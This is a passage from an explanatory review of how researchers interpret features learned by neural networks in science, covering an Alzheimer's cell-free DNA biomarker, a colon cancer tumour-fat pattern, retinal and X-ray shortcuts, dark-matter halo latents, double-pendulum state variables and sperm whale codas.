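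The one pattern with a direct laboratory test came from BPNet, not an SAE. It was easy to turn into an experiment because BPNet's motifs are written in DNA letters and the network predicts something a laboratory can measure. For most SAE features, researchers must first work out what change to the protein or DNA would add or remove the pattern. This is simple for the alanine feature. Researchers could lengthen or interrupt the alanine runs in several proteins, attach a fluorescent tag, and see under a microscope whether the proteins still reach the membrane.

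## Features in medical models

Medical researchers mostly test a feature by comparing groups of patients, because they can't edit a person's retina or tumour as a biologist might edit a protein. The groups may differ in how hospitals collected the data as well as in disease, so a feature can predict a diagnosis very well and have nothing to do with the illness.

### An SAE and a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

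Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates as short fragments called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. Enzymes tend to cut it between the spools, so the length of a fragment depends partly on how the cell packed its DNA. The fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes are active.

Pleiades, from the company Prima Mente, is a model of such DNA. Niki and colleagues (2025), in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens, and the largest version has 7 billion parameters. Each token stands for a DNA letter or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades' representations of DNA fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis. The classifier combines the fragments from each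 region of the genome, then combines the regions into one prediction per person.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes how the two companies tried to find out what the classifier relied on:

1. They trained probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its place in the genome less well.
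2. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer.
3. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance.
4. They compared the nine features with known properties of the fragments. All nine correlated strongly with length.
5. They built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone and tested it on other people.

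The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. The probes could not have corrected this expectation, since they show only what information a layer contains. The third and fourth steps revealed the unexpected correlation with length. However, the nine features responded to length in different ways, and some may also track a property that nobody compared them with.

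Goodfire also found that, in a three-dimensional summary of the layer, fragments lie along a U-shaped curve in order of length. The curve has special points near 147 base pairs (the DNA around one nucleosome) and 167 (that DNA plus the linking stretch). The write-up describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another, so it is unclear whether Pleiades separates lengths there more finely or less. Because 167 is a characteristic fragment length in everyone's blood, the curve is evidence that Pleiades learned how cells package DNA, but not that packaging changes in Alzheimer's.

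### What 25 test patients can show

The simple classifier is a logistic regression on 11 measurements of fragment length, and it doesn't use Pleiades or the SAE. For each of 354 regions, the researchers computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core. That gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidates. They replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions, then resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that their selection procedure chose at least 90 times.

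The test set was 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate study that differed in participants' ages, diagnostic method and possibly sample handling. The researchers applied the same procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the test set | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
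| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

AUROC is another name for AUC. If the test set had 12 patients and 13 controls, for instance, there would be 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them. Each patient would be in 13 pairs, so one unusual patient could change the AUROC by up to 0.08.

That is why the intervals are so wide. The interval for the fragment-length test runs from 0.56, which barely beats guessing, to 0.95, which would be excellent. The interval for methylation reaches 0.79, so methylation could be just as good.

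Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equal, however. The question is how uncertain the gap of 0.23 is. The intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13, so if the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.16

and its 95% interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.55. The estimates are not really independent, because the same 25 people took both tests. A better analysis would resample the people and recompute the gap each time, but Goodfire gives an interval only for each classifier. The claim that fragment length generalises better is therefore a reasonable bet rather than a result. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, pinning the AUROC down to within 0.05 would take roughly 15 times as many people, or nearly 400.

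The classifier failed on a Parkinson's dataset, with an AUROC of 0.51 (0.41–0.62). This may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, as Goodfire suggests, but a classifier that had learned some quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's data.

### How new was the finding?

Cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection. Only its proposed role in Alzheimer's was new, so this is the mildest of the four kinds of "unknown".

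Studies had already linked the length of cell-free DNA fragments to neurodegenerative disease, though not consistently. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (2025) cites a 2020 conference abstract in which Alzheimer's patients had less DNA at about 166 and 500 base pairs than healthy older people. Heuer (2024) reported shorter fragments in two groups of patients with ALS, another neurodegenerative disease. However, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) found no significant difference between 35 patients and 35 controls, whose median fragment lengths were 167 and 165 base pairs (p = 0.451).

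These results bear less directly on the simple classifier than they seem to, because it ranks regions by their average fragment length. Suppose three regions average 160, 165 and 170 base pairs, and so rank 1, 2 and 3. If a disease shortened every fragment by five base pairs, the ranks would stay the same. The classifier can't detect this kind of overall shift, which a median would show, but it can detect regional differences that a median would hide. So the regional pattern could well be new, and it could be real even though the 35 patients showed no overall change.

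Ranking also removes some artefacts. According to the 2025 review, the share of short fragments in healthy people's blood rises within 30 minutes of a meal. If the patients had eaten more recently than the controls, a classifier using raw lengths might detect the meal instead of the disease. Ranking would cancel a shift that affected all regions equally, but meals also change how much DNA different tissues release, which could affect some regions more than others. Goodfire acknowledges that it cannot tell whether fragment length tracks pathology or a confounder.

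The obvious remedy is a larger study. In January 2026, Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and it promised a publication on experimental validation in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*. Neither result appears to be out yet. The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente has deployed Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 British sites. Because SANDBOX uses the full model, a good result would show that the model is useful, but not that fragment length is the reason.

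Some outside evidence comes from a dataset record, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people but gives no accuracy. Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, probably describe the same project, since the cohort sizes nearly match. They found changes in several diseases but built their main classifier for liver disease. In The Pathologist's *Diagnostics Explores the Fragmentome* (2026), two of the lead researchers call the neurodegenerative results preliminary.

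### A tumour pattern that pathologists learned

In colon cancer, a network led researchers to a pattern that had no name yet, unlike fragment length, which already had a name before anyone examined the internals of Pleiades.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer. The training data included how long patients survived, but no annotations on the slides. The network's risk scores predicted five-year survival moderately well, with an AUC of about 0.70. Standard facts such as the tumour's stage and grade explained only 18% of the variation in the scores, so the network was responding mostly to something else.

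To find out what, the researchers cut the slides into small patches. A separate image-similarity model turned each tumour patch into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm grouped patches with similar embeddings. The researchers could then describe each patient by how much of each cluster their slides contained, much as an SAE describes an activation by its feature strengths. The clusters explained 73% to 80% of the variation in risk scores.

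The cluster most strongly linked to high risk showed small groups of poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that had lost much of their normal appearance) next to fat. The researchers called this pattern the tumour-adipose feature (TAF). *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* (2026) notes that pathologists had not defined it beforehand. They interpreted it after the clustering had isolated it.

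People could recognise the feature once they had seen examples. In the original study, annotators identified it with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy. In a separate test by L'Imperio and colleagues (2023), two pathologists learned to grade how much of the feature a tumour contained, then graded 258 colon cancers. In 90% of cases, they agreed on whether the feature was widespread.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most tumours do not have widespread TAF. If each pathologist called a fifth of the tumours widespread at random, they would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

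κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these numbers, κ would be 0.22 / 0.32, or 0.69, which matches the value L'Imperio and colleagues reported. That is good but not perfect agreement, and fairly normal for judgements made through a microscope.

The pathologists' grades also predicted survival. After adjusting for stage, patients whose tumours had the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of those whose tumours did not (95% CI 1.07–2.25). For widespread TAF compared with none, the ratio was 1.87. The confidence interval is wide, so the true effect could be small or large, but it is unlikely to be zero. These results are stronger evidence of learning than the chess puzzle results, because the pathologists had to identify the pattern itself.

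Pathologists found a pattern close to the model's feature without using the model. In the same year, a group of them published *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (2021), on a pattern they had noticed during routine diagnosis. A tumour counts as SARIFA-positive if at least five tumour cells touch fat cells directly, with no supporting tissue in between. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes SARIFA and the model's feature as very similar but not identical.

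Although this weakens the case that TAF lay outside human concepts, it strengthens the case that TAF is real, because a different group looking at different patients would be unlikely to notice a quirk of one laboratory's slides. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) also reports that SARIFA-positive stomach cancers show changes in fat metabolism and in the immune response, which suggests a possible mechanism.

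Wulczyn and colleagues suggested that the fat might reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, that fat cells might help the tumour, or that the feature might overlap with the irregular tumour edges that pathologists already record. They also warned that patients' treatments may have differed in ways that the data didn't capture. Doctors can use a predictive sign without answering these questions, but they would need answers before trying to treat the contact with fat as a cause.

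### Sex in retinal photographs

Researchers had a picture of the tumour feature to show to pathologists, but with retinal photographs they knew only that a network could do something that eye doctors could not. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network trained on about 1.8 million images could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

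Clinics don't need a model to predict sex from these photographs, but the task is a useful test case because sex is a familiar concept and is known for nearly every photograph, while the cues the model used were unfamiliar. If researchers can't find the cues here, they will struggle to find them for a disease whose diagnosis is uncertain.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Later studies confirmed that the signal exists, but most found it weaker. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of 0.80 on photographs from a mixed clinical population and 0.90 on three-dimensional scans. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated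 deep learning*, trained a network on 175,825 photographs and got 0.93. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that this network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on images from elsewhere. Some of what it had learned was probably specific to the original photographs or population, although most of the signal carried over to the new images.

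Heat maps did not explain the signal. The review reports that the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, was important in Korot and colleagues' model, while the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was important in Munk and colleagues' model. Even if both maps had highlighted the disc, they would not have shown which cue the network was using there. It might be the disc's colour, its shape, or the angle of the vessels that cross it.

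Measuring properties that people can see was more productive. Yamashita and colleagues did this in 2020 with colours, vessel positions and the shape of the optic disc. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) uses a score built from measured colours and examines whether it varies with body height and the length of the eye. The score describes a real difference between the sexes, but the network may rely on something else. A 2026 follow-up, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still calls the features behind the network's predictions elusive.

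Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked at visualisations of a trained network and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine of the guesses held in a second dataset, and five of those held again in a third. In male eyes, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quadrant. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

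The repeated testing is the best part of the design because, with 14 guesses and the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 0.7 false positives in the first test but only about 0.04 that passed both. The researchers then taught the cues to 26 ophthalmologists, who did significantly better after the lesson. Before it, they had done no better than chance or than a group of non-experts.

So people can learn at least some cues to a property they had been unable to see. It is unclear how much of the network's ability these cues explain. Several overlap because they concern how much vessel is visible, and nobody has shown that a classifier using only these five cues would come close to 0.97. The rest of the signal might be spread thinly over the image, like the faint difference in brightness between dog and cat pictures.

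### Hospital shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

During the pandemic, many groups trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often with excellent results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed why these results were misleading. The positive and negative images often came from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising the source. Their own networks had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but only about 0.7 to 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

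The researchers looked for the shortcuts with heat maps, which highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. They also trained a second kind of network to alter images so that negative ones resembled positive ones, and the reverse. This network changed the text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders as well as the lungs. Shoulder position can depend on whether a patient stood for the X-ray or was too ill to get up, so it can predict disease without showing what is happening in the lungs.

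A feature that responds to a text marker, such as the source tag on the horse photographs, could pass the tests for stability, intervention and prediction on held-out images.

Comparing a feature's AUC on pooled data with its AUC within each hospital can show whether it tracks the disease or only the hospital. Suppose hospital A contributes 100 X-rays, 90 of them from COVID-19 patients, and hospital B contributes 100, 10 of them from COVID-19 patients. A feature that is active on every image from A and no image from B has an AUC of 0.90 on the combined data. Within either hospital it has the same value for everyone, so its AUC is 0.50. The comparison can use existing data if the hospital is recorded for each image and each hospital has both patients and controls.

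### Telling biology from artefact

Several other tests work in the same way, by finding a situation in which disease and data collection come apart.

| Test | If the feature tracks biology | If it tracks an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Compare patients and controls within each hospital | The signal remains | The signal disappears |
| Use data from a hospital with different equipment and procedures | Most of the signal remains | The signal weakens or disappears |
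| Cover the relevant anatomy and keep the rest of the image | The signal disappears | The signal remains |
| Measure the same person twice, with different machines or sample handling | The value barely changes | The value changes |
| Follow patients over time | The value changes with the disease | The value has no relation to the disease |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Performance may drop at a new hospital because its patients are younger or less ill, and it may hold up because the two hospitals share a quirk. Covering the lungs in an image can leave real signs of disease visible elsewhere in the chest. Following patients over time helps only if treatment and equipment don't change along with the disease.

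The choice of test should depend on the most plausible artefact, which for the Alzheimer's classifier is how the blood was handled. Researchers could divide each sample, process the halves differently, and see whether the 11 measurements change. They could also take blood from the same people before and after a meal. Both experiments would be far cheaper than a large clinical study, and if either changed the measurements, the large study would be unnecessary. For the tumour feature, the separate set of 258 patients and the independent discovery of SARIFA have made an artefact unlikely, so the open question is the mechanism.

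#### Race in X-rays

Race prediction shows that a signal can remain predictive at new hospitals and still be unwelcome. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. AUCs for X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from other institutions. Radiologists cannot identify race from these scans and knew of no cue that would make it possible.

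The researchers tested the obvious explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses with an AUC of 0.61. The networks still predicted race after the researchers filtered the images until people could no longer tell that they were X-rays. The information was not confined to one part of the body, so covering a single region would not remove it.

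Anatomy may be only part of the explanation. William Lotter found in 2024 that the way hospitals acquire and process chest X-rays affects networks' predictions of race. Adjusting for some of these factors narrowed the gap between racial groups in how often a diagnostic network missed disease. An artefact can therefore persist from one hospital to another if both have the same pattern of care.

Wherever the signal comes from, a network that diagnoses disease could use race as a shortcut, for instance by learning from records in which doctors had underdiagnosed one group. A radiologist checking the image would see nothing wrong. A feature in a medical model that matches no known concept could carry this information. Researchers can test whether the feature predicts race, sex, age or hospital among patients with the same diagnosis, even if they can't say what the feature looks like.

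## Learned variables in physics, astronomy and animal communication

An unfamiliar learned variable is easier to interpret in a physics simulation than in medical data, because a physicist can rerun the simulation and save every step.

In the three main cases here, researchers designed a network around a handful of numbers, called latent variables, and trained it so that those numbers carried useful information. This differs from using an SAE, which breaks up the activations of a network that has already been trained. Like SAE features, these variables have no names, and most of the ways to interpret them work for both.

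### Dark matter haloes

Galaxies form inside haloes, which are large clumps of dark matter. A halo's density profile gives its average density at each distance r from the centre. Astronomers usually describe the profile with the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) formula:

ρ(r) = ρₛ / [(r/rₛ)(1 + r/rₛ)²]

The formula has two adjustable parameters, a density ρₛ and a radius rₛ. It accurately fits simulated haloes out to their boundary, which astronomers often define as the radius within which the average density is 200 times that of the universe. It fails further out, where matter is still falling in. Formulas for that region need several more parameters, which have little physical meaning.

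Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles*, trained a two-part network to find out how many numbers are needed to describe a profile. The encoder takes the density in a 131 × 131 × 131-cell cube around the halo and compresses it into a few latent variables. The decoder receives only these variables and a radius, and predicts the density at that radius. A penalty during training pushes the variables to be statistically independent, so that each describes a separate way in which profiles differ. The training haloes came from three simulations and the test haloes from a fourth.

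Two variables were enough to predict the profile up to the boundary about as accurately as the NFW formula. Out to twice that distance, the network needed three, and a fourth did not significantly improve its predictions. When the researchers changed one variable at a time, one raised or lowered the whole profile, another changed its steepness inside the boundary, and the third changed its shape outside.

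#### Mutual information

The researchers also measured how much each variable had in common with the density at each radius, using mutual information:

MI(x, y) = ∬ p(x, y) ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] dx dy

Here p(x, y) is how often a pair of values occurs, and p(x) p(y) is how often it would occur if the two quantities were independent. MI is zero only if they are independent, meaning knowing one does not help predict the other.

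Suppose a latent variable is high in half of the haloes, and half of the haloes have grown quickly in recent times. If the variable is high in exactly the fast-growing haloes, the mutual information (MI) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the two agree for 80% of haloes, with errors split evenly, MI is 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.19 nats, and if they agree for only half, MI is 0.

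Unlike ordinary correlation, mutual information (MI) detects relationships of any shape. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², the correlation is zero but the MI is 0.64 nats. This also helps with an unmatched sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, because a researcher has to guess which quantity the feature is related to but doesn't have to guess the form of the relationship.

Measuring mutual information (MI) and changing one variable at a time can give different impressions of the same variable. Changing only the variable for the overall level shifts the density at every radius, but this variable's MI with the density peaks at about 0.3 of the boundary radius and is low in the outskirts, where other factors account for most of the differences between haloes.

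#### A history the network never saw

In *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen (2023) gave the network only the final state of each simulation. They had also saved 91 snapshots as the simulations ran, so they could compare the latent variables with how each halo had gained mass.

The variable for the overall level had a mutual information of 2.07 with the halo's present mass. If both were normally distributed, that would mean a correlation of about 0.99. The steepness variable carried information about the halo's early growth, which astronomers already knew was related to the inner profile. The outer variable carried information about how fast the halo had gained mass over roughly the past 5 billion years.

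That period is roughly the time matter takes to cross a halo, 2r/v, where r is the boundary radius and v is the typical orbital speed. The boundary is defined so that the average density inside it is the same for every halo. This makes v proportional to r, so the crossing time is the same for haloes of every size. Matter that arrived within the last crossing time has not yet settled, and Lucie-Smith and colleagues conclude that this matter largely determines the outer profile.

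Astronomers already knew that a halo's growth rate affects how far out infalling matter travels on its first orbit. The new and unexpected finding was that a single number, closely related to recent growth, is enough to describe the halo's whole outer profile.

The result is more credible because it holds in a simulation that the network was not trained on, and because two networks trained on different ranges of radius learned similar steepness variables. But all four simulations used the same software and contained only dark matter, while real haloes also contain gas and stars. Mutual information also does not establish a cause. Researchers could test for one directly by rerunning the same halo with faster late growth and checking whether the outer variable changes. The software that set up these simulations supports such edits.

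### State variables from video

The halo researchers knew which quantities to compare with their latent variables. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) wanted a method that would work without knowing such quantities in advance.

State variables are numbers that together determine what a system will do next. A swinging pendulum needs two, its angle and its angular velocity. A colour video frame of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but even these don't determine the pendulum's state, because a single frame doesn't show which way it is moving. The researchers therefore used pairs of frames:

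1. Train a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, by way of a latent vector with 64 or 8,192 numbers.
2. Estimate how many dimensions the latent vectors really occupy.
3. Train a second network to compress each latent vector into exactly that many variables and rebuild it from them.

The second step relies on counting neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a surface the number grows fourfold, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. If doubling the distance gives 26 times as many neighbours, d is log₂ 26, or about 4.7. (The estimator that the researchers used combines many such comparisons.)

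Chen and colleagues' method estimated that describing a double pendulum, a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end, takes 4.7 variables (Columbia Engineering, 2022). The correct number is 4, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. Ordinary rounding would give 5, but Chen and colleagues round to the nearest even number, 4, because positions and velocities come in pairs. The count therefore depended on some knowledge of physics, though they describe the method as needing none.

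The method gave 8 variables for a lava lamp, 8 for an air dancer (the inflatable figure that waves outside car dealerships) and 24 for the flames in a fireplace, but nobody knows the correct number for any of these.

The four variables were useful for long-term prediction. When the researchers repeatedly fed the network's predictions for the double pendulum back into it, predictions made with the larger latent vectors soon became blurred or empty frames. Predictions that passed through the four variables stayed stable much longer, although they were less accurate over a single step.

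#### Why the variables are not unique

Two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely followed the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones.

This is less mysterious than it sounds. Suppose the state of a single pendulum is its angle θ and its angular velocity ω, and a network learns these two variables instead:

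u = θ + ω

v = θ − ω

Neither u nor v matches a textbook quantity, but together they contain the same information as θ and ω, because θ = (u + v)/2 and ω = (u − v)/2. We can therefore predict just as much from u and v.

The same is true of any reversible transformation. If s is a system's state, F is the rule that gives the next state, and f is a reversible function, then w = f(s) is also a complete description. Its rule is

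next w = f(F(f⁻¹(w)))

Both descriptions make identical predictions, so no amount of video can show that one is right and the other wrong. People may still prefer θ and ω because they are easier to measure or give simpler equations.

The transformation does have to be reversible. Chen and colleagues mention kinetic and potential energy as an alternative pair for the pendulum, but a pendulum 10° to the right of centre can have the same two energies whether it is rising or falling, so the energies alone do not determine what happens next.

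The two unexplained variables are probably mixtures of familiar quantities. The angles and angular velocities determine how a double pendulum moves, so any correct state variable must be a function of them. Together, the four learned variables contained much of this familiar information. In the preprint, a small network trained on labelled examples estimated both arm angles from them with errors of about 10°, compared with 17° or more from four PCA components. Its estimates of the angular velocities were rougher, with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second.

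Columbia Engineering announced in a headline that its roboticists had discovered "alternative physics". For the double pendulum, this is true only in the sense that u and v are an alternative to θ and ω. The flame variables could include something new, but they could equally well be unfamiliar mixtures of temperature, flow and brightness.

SAE features that change between random seeds can pose a similar problem, as when two dictionaries span the same plane with different directions. A researcher who cannot match a single feature to a known concept should therefore try to predict known quantities from several features together. If this works, the feature may be part of an unusual description of something familiar.

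Extra requirements can narrow the choice of variables. SAEs favour sparse descriptions, and the halo network favoured independent variables. But independence still leaves many options, because rotating two independent, normally distributed variables of equal spread produces another independent pair. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) instead requires the variables to change smoothly over time. This makes a system's behaviour easier to analyse, but many smooth descriptions remain possible.

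### Sperm whale codas

Researchers knew the right answer for the double pendulum, but nobody knows which properties of a sperm whale's calls carry meaning. The whales exchange codas, series of clicks that last less than two seconds, and biologists sort these by the number and timing of the clicks. A 1+1+3 coda, for example, has two separate clicks followed by three in quick succession. The types differ between clans, so codas appear to signal identity, but little else is known about them.

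Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained a generative adversarial network on 2,209 recorded codas of five common types. It has three parts:

- A generator turns random numbers and a five-bit code into sound.
- A discriminator learns to distinguish the generated sounds from real codas, which pushes the generator to produce more realistic ones.
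- A third network tries to recover the code from the sound, which pushes the generator to give each bit a detectable effect.

The researchers reasoned that, with only five bits available, the generator would use them for properties that matter in producing convincing codas.

To find those properties, they set one bit at a time to values as high as 12.5, far above the training maximum of 1, and kept the other bits at zero. They did this for 2,500 sets of random numbers and measured the sounds. The effect of setting a bit to t is

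effect(t) = average of Y at t − average of Y at a baseline value

where Y is a property such as the number of clicks. Within the training range, several bits affected the same property. At extreme values, one main effect of each bit tended to dominate.

Bit 1 controlled the number of clicks and how regularly they were spaced. Bit 0 controlled their average frequency, and bit 3 controlled how much the frequency varied from click to click. Above the training range, raising bit 0 by one unit increased the average frequency by about 129, while the other bits changed it by between −15 and 11 on the same scale. The researchers did not identify a property for bits 2 and 4.

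Biologists already considered the number of clicks important, so finding it among the learned features is a useful check on the method, like the recovery of known body parts in the fish images. In a separately trained model with six bits, one bit again controlled the number of clicks. The generator also produced codas with more clicks than any in its training data. These were more regular, as real whales' long codas often are.

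The researchers changed the bits directly, so the experiment is good evidence about what the generator does, but much weaker evidence about whales. A generator has to imitate everything that makes a recording sound real, including effects of the equipment or the whale's anatomy that other whales may ignore. The method also can test only properties that someone thinks to measure, so bits 2 and 4 may control something nobody has looked for.

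#### Vowel-like patterns in real recordings

The frequency results led the team back to the recordings. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) started with 1,375 codas from whales wearing recording tags and excluded 161, mostly because they could not identify the whale. They removed the gaps between clicks, which made the frequency patterns easier to see and hear.

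The codas fell into two groups, those with one prominent frequency peak and those with two, which the researchers called a-codas and i-codas by analogy with human vowels. Each kind occurred in more than one whale and with more than one timing pattern. In some codas the peaks rose or fell from click to click, and the researchers compared these to diphthongs, gliding vowels like the one in "ride".

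They also proposed a mechanism in which a pair of structures called phonic lips makes the click and an air sac in the whale's head acts as a resonator, much as the vocal tract shapes the sound from a person's vocal folds. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown what the patterns do, and that the patterns may be a by-product of a process that carries no meaning.

Other marine biologists criticized the study in *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* (Science News, 2025). Luke Rendell called the comparison with vowels nonsense and said there was no evidence that whales respond to the pattern. He also noted that each click consists of several pulses, which can create similar ripples in a recording. Stephanie King suspected that the pattern reflects how aroused the whale is, a possibility that Shane Gero, one of the whale researchers, accepts. Denise Herzing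 disliked the word "vowel" but thought the pattern was well worth exploring. Beguš replied that recordings made by other laboratories with different equipment show the same pattern, but that work was unpublished at the time.

The team released its data, so outsiders could check the analysis. One did so in the LessWrong post *how articulate are the whales*, expecting the two groups to disappear under different settings for detecting peaks. But for more than half of the settings, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same.

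The author accepts the pattern but attributes it to interference. Sound from a click leaves the head directly and again, slightly later, after reflecting off the air sac. If the reflection has relative strength a and a delay of τ seconds, it multiplies the power at frequency f by

1 + a² + 2a cos(2πfτ)

This creates peaks at intervals of 1/τ. A delay of 0.25 milliseconds, for instance, would put them 4,000 hertz apart.

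According to the post, whales cannot control this effect because a click lasts at most 5 milliseconds, too short for any known muscle to shape it. Commenters objected that a whale could adjust its anatomy between clicks. The objection seems right, since human vowels also depend on reflections inside the vocal tract, and speakers don't need to move their tongues with every pulse of their vocal folds. Even if interference produces the peaks, whales might still control them.

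Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, report that the two groups are related to the traditional coda types. The 1+1+3 codas were evenly split between the a and i forms, while a-codas were more common among the other types the team analysed (National Geographic, *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*). The a-codas also lasted significantly longer. The researchers argue that random by-products of clicking would not show these patterns.

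That is reasonable evidence against an artefact that affects all codas equally. It doesn't rule out arousal, because an excited whale might change its timing, its choice of coda and its frequencies at once. A playback experiment would be more informative. Researchers could play whales the a and i versions of the same coda and see whether they respond differently.

### How far each case got

| Learned variable | Description | Independent data | Mechanism |
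|---|---|---|---|
| Outer shape of a halo | Closely related to recent growth | A held-out simulation, but no telescope data | Infalling matter that has not yet settled |
| Two of the double pendulum's four variables | None that fits either variable alone | Restarting the program gives different variables | Known mechanics govern the system, but nobody has translated the variables |
| Frequency properties of whale codas | One or two peaks, steady or changing | Real codas show the pattern, but data from other laboratories were unpublished in November 2025 | A proposed resonance in the air sac, with its control and function in dispute |

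The halo variable has the best explanation, although nobody has yet found it in the sky. The whale variables are visible in real recordings, but their purpose is unknown. The halo variable is better understood largely because Lucie-Smith and colleagues had the complete history of every halo, while whale researchers seldom know what an animal was doing when it produced a coda. Project CETI, the organisation behind the whale research, is now collecting data on the whales' locations and activities.

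### SAE studies of galaxies and weather

*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) applies SAEs to two models of galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope, one trained with labels and one without. It compares the features found by SAEs and by PCA with labels from Galaxy Zoo, a project whose volunteers classify galaxies by answering a fixed set of questions. In the model trained with labels, PCA mostly found features that matched those questions. The SAEs matched the Galaxy Zoo labels better than PCA did, and they also found interpretable features that the questions do not cover.

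Of these SAE studies, this one comes closest to finding features that experts had not named. But astronomers know far more concepts than a volunteer questionnaire can cover, so a feature that matches none of its questions may be a familiar concept that was not annotated. A useful next step, suggested by the halo study, is to compare such features with information the model never received, such as a galaxy's spectrum or surroundings.

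*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) examines GraphCast, a model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe, and the sparse autoencoder describes each point with 32 active features out of 4,096. The study sensibly tests a feature's physical meaning against outside measurements, but a comparison with known properties of cyclones cannot identify a feature that tracks something else.

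Standard SAEs may also be a poor fit for weather. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) points out that a blocking high, a stationary area of high pressure, does not just become "more blocking" as the pressure pattern strengthens. Its method replaces ReLU with a separate learned curve for each feature, so a feature can switch on at a sharp threshold, level off, or rise and then fall. If standard SAEs split such phenomena into pieces, some unmatched features in weather models could be fragments of patterns that meteorologists know well.

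Astronomical models can also learn artifacts of how their data were collected. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports a signal related to survey detection that outweighs the image and biases estimates of galaxies' average redshift, a measure of distance. A feature that depends on such a signal might predict distances within one survey without describing anything visible in the galaxies. Researchers could check for this by comparing the feature's strength on images of the same galaxies from two surveys.
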